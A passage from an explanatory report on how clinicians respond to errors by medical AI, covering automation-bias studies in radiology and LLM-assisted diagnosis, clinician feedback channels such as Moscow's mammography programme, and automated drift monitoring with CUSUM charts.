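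Many experiments report only overall accuracy, which mixes the two. It also doesn't separate clinicians who believed a wrong output from those who rejected it but chose another wrong answer.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product but the researchers had supplied. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

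| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

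In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

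### Cancers the AI did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how both an AI's misses and its false alarms affected ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

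The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second with the AI (0.44 against 0.47).

In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity was still higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Practice could also have contributed, because everyone read without the AI first.

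The researchers suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But a more sensitive AI usually makes more marks, which take time to check. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Differences between radiologists

Experience affected how much AI misled clinicians in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, but it did not predict who benefited from AI in a much larger study by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. The 140 radiologists in the study estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without the AI's estimates. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100.

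The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point improvement to a 1.3-point deterioration. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict the effect. Skill at reading without AI did not predict it either when the researchers measured skill and benefit on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, largely because someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases tends to do better the next time, with or without help.

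The results are compatible with those of the smaller experiments, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was mostly right, while the smaller experiments measured responses to AI errors. Large errors misled radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study too. When the AI was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' answers improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their answers got worse by 17 points, but errors that large occurred in only 371 of more than 176,000 assessments.

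Radiologists can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Yu's co-authors. The AI ranked X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. If a hospital urged its radiologists to trust the AI more, they could also become more likely to accept its errors.

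### Doctors using language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis or a treatment plan in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an early randomised trial in which some of 50 doctors could use GPT-4 on difficult written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

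More recent trials have found clearer benefits. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American doctors write plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI assistance improved their plans, but the doctors left out many of the AI's good recommendations and scored below the best models working alone. The doctors' own plans combined with everything GPT-5.4 recommended would have scored higher than either alone.

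A doctor would usually have done better by accepting the advice. But the models also made potentially severe errors, and more than 80% of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. As with a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, the doctor has to identify what is missing without the AI's help.

Chanda and colleagues measured how doctors respond when a language model is wrong. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from CORA, a system that cites medical sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with CORA. In 48 decisions, CORA gave a wrong answer after the doctor had answered correctly. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (65%) and changed it in the other 17.

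People may also be poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. If clinicians are similar, a hospital can't ask them how much the AI influenced them to find out whether they are catching its errors.

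### Explanations as a safeguard

One common proposal is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer, so they can recognise faulty reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations, which were heatmaps of the image areas that had most influenced the model.

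One of the biased models predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, a shortcut like those in the earlier audits. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap for this model that highlighted bone density outside the lungs, which is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

| AI advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
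|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost to the biased models, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat, but they did not restore clinicians' accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen biases that the heatmaps would expose.

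Citations have a similar weakness. When CORA was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support its answer, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in 8 of 23. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a citation supported it. Still, the result suggests that citations help doctors reject a wrong answer when the citations don't seem to support it, and make the answer more persuasive when they do.

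### Training, warnings and reading first

Training in using AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions offered to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

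The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

Clinicians may catch more AI errors when they know that an opinion comes from an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. When told that the first reader was an AI, the radiologists corrected its errors in 19.1% of all cases, compared with 13.6% when its identity was hidden. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mainly because they dismissed more of its false alarms.

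However, scepticism also led second readers in this study to dismiss 13 correct findings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes the same problem in a larger NHS reader study, in which 22 readers settled 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that were found later.

Clinicians could also form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than using the AI alone. Forming an opinion first is not a complete safeguard, because doctors in the CORA study recorded their own answers before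 seeing the AI's and still gave up 17 correct ones.

There is less evidence on the effect of showing clinicians the AI's confidence. Rajpurkar reported that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, and that uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse. He proposed showing advice only to clinicians who are unsure. This would protect the correct judgments of confident clinicians, but it would do little to protect unsure clinicians from wrong advice that the AI gave with high confidence.

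### Why average accuracy can still improve

The best evidence that AI can help clinicians comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Sánchez's review, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also cites a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, which detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

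Clinicians could produce these results even if they were poor at detecting the AI's errors, because an accurate AI gives them many more chances to correct their own mistakes than to copy its mistakes. Suppose clinicians working alone are right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and are equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. They adopt the AI's answer half the time when it is right and they are wrong, and also half the time when it is wrong and they are right, so their self-reliance is only 50%.

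| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 20% | AI wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Own mistakes corrected | +95 | +80 | +70 |
| Right answers given up | −20 | −80 | −120 |
| Right with AI | 875 | 800 | 750 |

With the most accurate AI, the clinicians gain 75 correct diagnoses, even though they abandon half of their correct answers when the AI is wrong. If drift raises its error rate to 30%, clinicians with the same habits do worse than they would alone. A trial conducted while the AI was working well would not have revealed this weakness.

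Testing an accurate model provides little evidence about whether clinicians catch its errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and its errors led pathologists into harmful mistakes in 12 of those. Average accuracy would barely have changed even if there had been several times as many harmful mistakes.

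MASAI likewise shows that AI-supported screening worked well in that programme with that AI, but not that the radiologists would have noticed if the AI had deteriorated, as in the Royal College's case of the mammography upgrade. Researchers would need to measure the radiologists' responses to the AI's errors separately to find that out.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it, which would make them less able to catch its errors. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that sometimes become cancer, on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

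Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

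The study is observational, so it cannot establish that using AI caused the fall. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could explain it. Patient mix is a particular concern because, once a centre has AI, the examinations still done without it may not be typical. The study also cannot show whether any loss of skill lasts.

A Norwegian study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

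| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is fairly good evidence against a large general loss of skill, but the two studies may not conflict. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have depended on it. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and small adenomas accounted for most of AI's benefit in the randomised trial. Doctors could have become worse at finding these small polyps without any effect on the Norwegian figures.

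AI might even build skill in doctors who are still training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### What laboratory reading misses

Clinicians behave differently when no patient depends on the result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same mammograms in real screening and in a laboratory set with many more cancers. Sensitivity rose from 61% in real screening to 81% in the laboratory, while specificity fell from 98% to 67%. In the laboratory, readers were much more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, perhaps because they expected to find cancer and a false alarm would not send anyone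 for a biopsy.

If six in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of the cancers, a reader will encounter one missed cancer in about 1,700 mammograms, compared with 14 in 60 in Taib's experiment. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. Readers in routine screening could therefore be worse at catching the AI's misses than Taib's were, though they may take more care because the patients are real.

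Clinicians usually face less time pressure in experiments than at work. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, with no other patients waiting. On a busy shift, clinicians may have less time to question a plausible answer, and they may value the AI mainly because it saves time.

Most experiments are also too short to show how habits develop. Yu and colleagues could not determine whether radiologists got better at using the AI as they saw more cases. After months of mostly correct advice, clinicians might learn where a particular AI tends to fail, or they might stop checking. In one NHS study, readers and the AI agreed more over time, which fits either explanation.

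## Records of clinician feedback

A clinician who notices an AI's error in an experiment only has to give the right answer, but in a hospital they also have to report the error, or the AI will repeat it. Hospitals collect these reports in several ways, each of which misses some errors.

### How clinicians report errors

| Channel | What it records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree button beside the AI's result | The radiologist's verdict on one case | The reason, and every case on which nobody clicked |
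| Reason typed when overriding an alert | Why the clinician did not follow the alert | Any separation between complaints about the alert and notes about the patient |
| Feedback link inside an alert | A rating and sometimes a comment, tagged with the alert and the patient's visit | Alerts that should have fired but didn't |
| Service ticket | A description of a malfunction that IT staff can follow until they fix it | Wrong results that don't look like malfunctions |
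| Case-review meeting | A discussion of selected cases | Routine cases |
| Comparison of the AI's output with the signed report | Every discrepancy, whether or not anyone complained | Errors that the radiologist shared |

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 American and European radiologists who had experience with AI or an interest in it. Their departments' feedback channels included a folder in the image archive for doubtful cases, a secure upload of anonymised scans to the vendor, and a QR code that opened a feedback form. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI at the time, mostly because their projects were still under evaluation.

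The University of Pennsylvania uses software to measure liver fat on CT scans. Radiologists there have both an online feedback form and a weekly meeting where they can tell researchers and IT staff about problems, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024).

Comparing the AI's output with signed reports can reveal disagreements even when no one complains. In the lung-nodule study described earlier, Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues extracted the details of each nodule from 650 reports by hand. Of the 546 scans with a discrepancy, 340 involved nodules that could affect the patient's care. In 180 of those, the AI and the report differed on whether a nodule was there, and in the other 160 they differed on its size, type or location. A disagree button would have recorded at most that these 546 scans had a discrepancy, without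 showing what the AI and the report disagreed about.

However, the radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports, so a wrong measurement copied from the AI counted as agreement. Software can extract diagnoses from reports much faster than people can, and one radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed used it. Others doubted its accuracy, which would make it unclear whether a discrepancy came from the AI or from the software misreading the report.

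### Comments on 47 million alerts

Two American hospital groups, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville, put feedback links in alerts that followed fixed rules. Clinicians could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and add a comment, or type a reason when they overrode the alert. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, counted the responses from January 2019 to June 2022. The study left out predictive models, which did not yet have an equivalent feedback tool.

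| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Comments typed at an override | 393,444 (1.8%) | 229,826 (0.9%) |
| Ratings through the link | 6,028 | 767 |
| Share of ratings that were negative | 59% | 80% |
| Comments through the link | 2,033 | 606 |

Clinicians wrote one comment through the link for every 18,000 alerts. Override comments were over 200 times as common, but many were not about the alert. In a random sample of 200 comments from both channels, 19% complained that the alert should not have fired and 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 22% explained why the patient was an exception, for example because they were going home that day. Some clinicians typed their passwords by mistake. Others typed messages for colleagues, such as a note that an implant was safe for MRI, which the MRI staff would never receive.

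Rubins and colleagues describe four repairs. In one, staff had temporarily set a drug-interaction alert to fire for every adult so they could take a screenshot, and this version went live by accident. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, though the same complaint reached the help desk more slowly. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient visits.

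Another alert warned anaesthetists that a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker. One user wrote that the patient had already received one, and the team found that the alert's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol, a common drug of this type. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. The team also switched off an alert at a small hospital because the hospital's way of working made it fire for every patient.

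The fourth repair was to a set of sepsis alerts. Clinicians constantly complained that the patients were not septic and that it was unclear why the alerts had fired. The team added the relevant risk factors, vital signs and test results to the alert text. This explained the alerts better, and clinicians seemed to prefer the new version, but the alerts fired as often as before and were no more accurate.

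A single comment was enough to identify the kind of fault in the beta-blocker alert, but not to estimate how often it occurred. Only the fall in the firing rate showed the team that nearly all of the alerts had been unnecessary.

Figures on repair times, and on the share of reports that lead to a repair, are hard to find. Rubins and colleagues give a repair time for only one of their four cases and don't say how many comments led to a change. Reading the comments also takes staff time. The team at Mass General Brigham spent about an hour every working day on override comments, plus up to half an hour checking patients' charts.

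### The Moscow mammography programme

Moscow's health department has tested commercial AI on the city's scans since 2020. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) followed one product, Celsus Mammography, through five versions. The testers measured each version's accuracy on 100 mammograms, half of them with suspicious findings, and required an AUROC of at least 0.81 before the AI could process live scans.

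| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% | First version tested; failed |
| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% | More training data, better image processing |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% | New categories that radiologists had asked for, more training data |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% | More types of finding, new network design, more training data |
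| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% | Tested before the city's health insurance began paying for the service |

The AI went live in March 2021 and had processed 593,261 mammograms from 112 medical facilities by the end of 2022. Each month the testers sent the developer a report on technical failures and an expert's review of a random sample of cases. Most technical failures were incomplete analyses, in which the AI processed only some of a patient's four images. The causes included badly configured mammography machines, technicians' mistakes and developer errors, so retraining the model would not have fixed all of them.

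Radiologists could also click to agree or disagree with the AI. The programme collected 8,406 responses from 33 radiologists, who agreed in 6,661 cases (79.2%) and disagreed in 1,745. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the new categories in version 0.16.0 to radiologists' requests, but they don't report how many of the disagreements led to a change.

The product clearly improved on the test set, but it is hard to tell how much the feedback contributed. The largest gains in accuracy came with more training data and changes to the network, which the developer might have made anyway. The test set also had only 50 abnormal mammograms, so an AI whose true sensitivity is 85% could easily score anywhere from 75% to 95%. The testers appear to have used the same 100 mammograms every time, so the developer may also have gradually fitted the product to those images.

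The monthly expert reviews have a similar problem. The average score rose from 63 to 72 out of 100 but dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of expert. But version 0.17.0 also arrived in month 15, and its specificity on the test set was eight points lower than the previous version's, so the dip could have been an early sign of more false alarms. Because only one expert reviewed the cases at a time, we can't tell from the scores whether the change of expert or the new version explains the dip. Having both experts score the same cases for a month would have helped to settle this.

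### What 79% agreement means

An agreement rate of 79.2% does not measure accuracy. About 90% of the Moscow mammograms with a recorded category were normal or benign according to the radiologist, so a program that called every mammogram normal would have matched the radiologist's overall verdict about 90% of the time while finding no cancers.

The figure may not even be a good estimate of how often radiologists agreed with the AI. If the responses cover the same period as the mammograms, radiologists responded to only 1.4% of them. One of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues said that people tend to click on the errors rather than the normal cases. If radiologists disagreed with the AI on 5% of 10,000 mammograms, and clicked on 5% of their disagreements and 1% of their agreements, they would record 25 disagreements and 95 agreements. The recorded disagreement rate would be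 20.8%, the same as in Moscow, so the true rate there could have been 5%, 20% or something else.

Even a complete count of disagreements would not show whether the clinician or the AI was right, as the fracture and lung-nodule studies described earlier showed. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, radiologists agreed with the AI in 81% to 84% of readings, similar to the rate in Moscow. Judged against a reference standard, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

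*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases, and this majority was right in 76 of them.

### Where reports get lost

The most obvious weakness of feedback is that clinicians give little of it. They respond more often when asked directly. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, an AI looked for cancer patients who were likely to change treatment soon, and the researchers emailed their doctors a short survey. The doctors answered 12% of the emails, and half of the doctors answered at least one.

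Adding feedback links to more alerts does not necessarily bring more responses per alert. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts* (Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues) describes a health system that put a survey in seven high-priority alerts in July 2024 and received 72 responses by October. It then put a simpler tool in about 400 alerts and received 1,956 responses by late March. Responses per alert fell from about ten in under three months to about five in nearly six months. The first seven alerts may have fired more often than the rest, which would explain some of the fall.

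A small group of clinicians can also supply most of the reports. The Moscow programme received an average of 255 responses from each of its 33 radiologists, so a few with strong opinions could have shifted the agreement rate considerably. At Mass General Brigham, 35,832 people typed override comments but only 1,128 commented through the feedback link. Neither study reports how much the most active users contributed.

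Clinicians notice false alarms more easily than misses, and their feedback reflects this. They can't use a link inside an alert to report an alert that never appeared, and Rubins and colleagues' sample had no category for missing alerts. Yet misses can be the larger problem. Of the 76 AI errors among the disagreements in the study of children's fractures, 52 were misses.

Clinicians' general impressions may be skewed in the same way. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 18.5% thought the AI's false alarms were acceptably rare, while 43.1% thought it rarely missed important bleeds. The second impression may be accurate, but a radiologist who overlooks the same bleed as the AI won't count it as a miss.

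Many reports also leave out the cause. About two thirds of the ratings at Mass General Brigham had no comment, so the team had too little information to investigate them. Incomplete responses can still be useful when counted together. In a project described by Antonescu and colleagues, a sudden rise in responses without a rating helped the team find and fix a new alert. Even a detailed report may not reveal the cause by itself. Cook and colleagues found that tickets about one failing algorithm at the Mayo Clinic each looked unique until they were examined together in an annual review.

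Finding the cause of a disagreement usually means going back to the patient's records. In the cancer study, doctors disagreed with the AI in 44 survey responses. The researchers reviewed these cases and found only one clear false positive. In 27 of them, the cancer was progressing slowly, or the scans were mixed or unclear, so the doctor and the AI could reasonably have differed.

Clinicians may stop reporting if nobody replies. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that coworkers go back to their old routine unless they regularly hear what their feedback achieved. Rubins and colleagues tried to answer every comment left through the link, and found that clinicians were often grateful and mentioned other problems too. This evidence is anecdotal, but a hospital could fairly easily test whether replies keep clinicians reporting by replying promptly in some departments and not in others.

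Finally, a report may never reach the manufacturer, which is usually the only party that can retrain the model. Fujifilm's *Using the Synapse AI Feedback Form* describes a button in the company's image viewer that lets radiologists agree or disagree and add a comment of up to 500 characters, but the hospital's system administrator has to send this feedback to Fujifilm. Another radiologist in Chow and colleagues' study said that the vendor had not set up any feedback mechanism. Hospitals' privacy rules can also delay or prevent the sharing of scans that a vendor would need to investigate a report.

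A technical standard could remove some of these obstacles. Kammerer (2025) describes one, released for trial use in June 2025, for passing on radiologists' assessments of AI results. Under a draft proposal from IHE, an organisation that develops standards for exchanging medical data, the image archive would store each acceptance or rejection, and the hospital could send the data to the vendor or regulator. Radiologists could also send back a corrected result, which would give the developer much more information than a rejection. The standard would not require the developer to use this feedback.

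### A proposal for mandatory open feedback

In 2025, Rebecca Mathias and colleagues proposed that digital health products, including those that use AI, should have to collect feedback inside their own interface. According to TU Dresden's *Digital health applications* (2025), users would leave feedback much as they do in an app store, and the product would send it to a national platform. Mathias told Ross Law of Medical Device Network that some of the data should be public, so that manufacturers could not ignore complaints.

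The main argument for a national platform is that a problem is harder to dismiss when many people report it than when one or two do. The platform could connect complaints from hospitals that don't know about each other's complaints, perhaps before anyone is seriously hurt. Mathias thinks the EU could introduce the system through guidance or an implementing act under existing device law, or by making it a condition of reimbursement. She expects resistance from companies that don't want their products' problems made public, but argues that companies with good products could benefit from the publicity.

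Pooling would work best for sudden, visible faults like the drug-interaction alert that fired for every adult. Public star ratings are a weaker idea because they may mostly measure annoyance. Alerts in Antonescu and colleagues' project generally scored between 1.4 and 2.2 out of 5. A sensitive sepsis alert that interrupts nurses all day could get a worse rating than one that seldom interrupts them but misses most cases. Raw complaint counts would also make widely used products look worse, so the platform would have to publish how often clinicians used each one.

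Privacy is a serious objection to publishing comments, but not to collecting them. Clinicians who type passwords and patient details into a hospital's comment box will probably do the same on a national platform. The platform could publish totals and categories and let only investigators read the comments themselves.

Liability is harder to deal with. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that radiologists at a European congress asked whether a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them. If a radiologist rejects the AI's warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the recorded rejection is dated evidence of the mistake. Anonymous feedback would reduce this risk, but nobody could reply to the reporter or ask for details. A confidential system in which only the investigating team could identify the reporter would be a reasonable compromise, provided the law protected its records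 from use in court.

The workload depends on what "mandatory" means. If the manufacturer must provide a button but clinicians can ignore it, the response rate will probably stay low. If clinicians must respond every time, they lose some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and many will click "agree" without thinking. At five seconds a click, responding for every mammogram in the Moscow programme would have taken about 820 hours.

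Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), writing for the European Society of Radiology in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, recommend that hospitals collect performance data systematically, with dedicated staff, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. They would still let users record feedback on the same platform, where colleagues at the hospital could see it.

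A hospital could keep an optional button for reporting unusual faults and also require radiologists to give feedback on a random sample of scans. In Moscow, sampling one scan in 50 would have produced nearly 12,000 responses and taken about 16 hours of clicking in total. That is more responses than the programme received, and radiologists would not have chosen which cases to answer. An independent reader would still have to check some of the cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed, and some where they disagreed, to find out whether each was right.

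## Records of automated drift monitoring

An automated monitor checks a model at regular intervals, whereas feedback from clinicians depends on someone noticing a problem and taking the time to report it. The monitor can track the model's inputs, outputs or accuracy, but each choice leaves some problems undetected.

| What the monitor watches | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner, a renamed image series, younger patients | A change in what the same findings mean, such as a new diagnostic guideline |
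| Outputs | A jump in the share of scans the model flags | New errors that leave that share unchanged |
| Accuracy against a reference standard | A fall in sensitivity or specificity | A fall too small or too recent for the number of verified cases, and any error the reference standard shares |

In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the AI raised 585 alarms, 90 of them true. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% while its false alarms rose from 495 to 525, it would still raise 585 alarms, and a monitor that counted alarms would detect no change. The monitor can also signal a problem when the model is working well. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, a good model should flag more chest X-rays.

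### The cumulative-sum chart

If a model normally flags 10% of scans, a batch of 100 will often contain anywhere from 5 to 15 flagged scans by chance, so a moderate rise is hard to see in any one batch. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from scan to scan. The version for a model's outputs keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

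- If the model flags scan t, Wₜ = ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)].
- If it doesn't, Wₜ = ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)].

Here p is the expected probability that the model flags the scan, and R is the odds ratio the hospital wants to detect. With p = 10% and R = 2, the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the share of flagged scans from 10% to about 18%. Each flagged scan adds 0.60 and each unflagged scan subtracts 0.095.

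If the model flags 10 scans in 100, the steps add up to −2.6, so the total stays close to zero. If it flags 18 in 100, they add up to about +3. With an alarm limit of 4, the chart would detect the doubled odds after a little over 100 scans on average. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

The expected probability can also vary by patient. If the model flags 30% of 80-year-olds and 2% of 20-year-olds, a flagged 80-year-old adds 0.43 and a flagged 20-year-old adds 0.67. This adjustment keeps an influx of older patients from setting off the alarm.

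### The cost of checking accuracy

A hospital that wants to know whether its model has become less accurate needs verified diagnoses. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for a one-sided test gives the number of diseased patients it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

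If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to verify about 6,900 scans to find 69 patients who have it. At five minutes a scan, this takes 575 hours of expert reading. Detecting a fall to 85% would require about 250 diseased patients, or 25,000 scans. Using the radiologists' routine reports instead would add almost no work, but those reports leave out the cases that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

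A fall in specificity is much easier to detect because healthy patients are plentiful. At the Danish hospital, about 20 verified healthy patients would have given an 80% chance of detecting the bleed detector's twenty-point shortfall in specificity, and the hospital scanned that many in two or three days.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The fullest hospital account of automated monitoring comes from Cook and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. The team formed in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Before that, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting to finish a report.

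The team now monitors at three intervals. Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use. Every week, the team receives a list of how often each algorithm ran, and control charts compare the counts with earlier years. Other weekly checks raise an alert when a new scanner model appears or an image setting falls outside the range seen before. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm with the people who use it.

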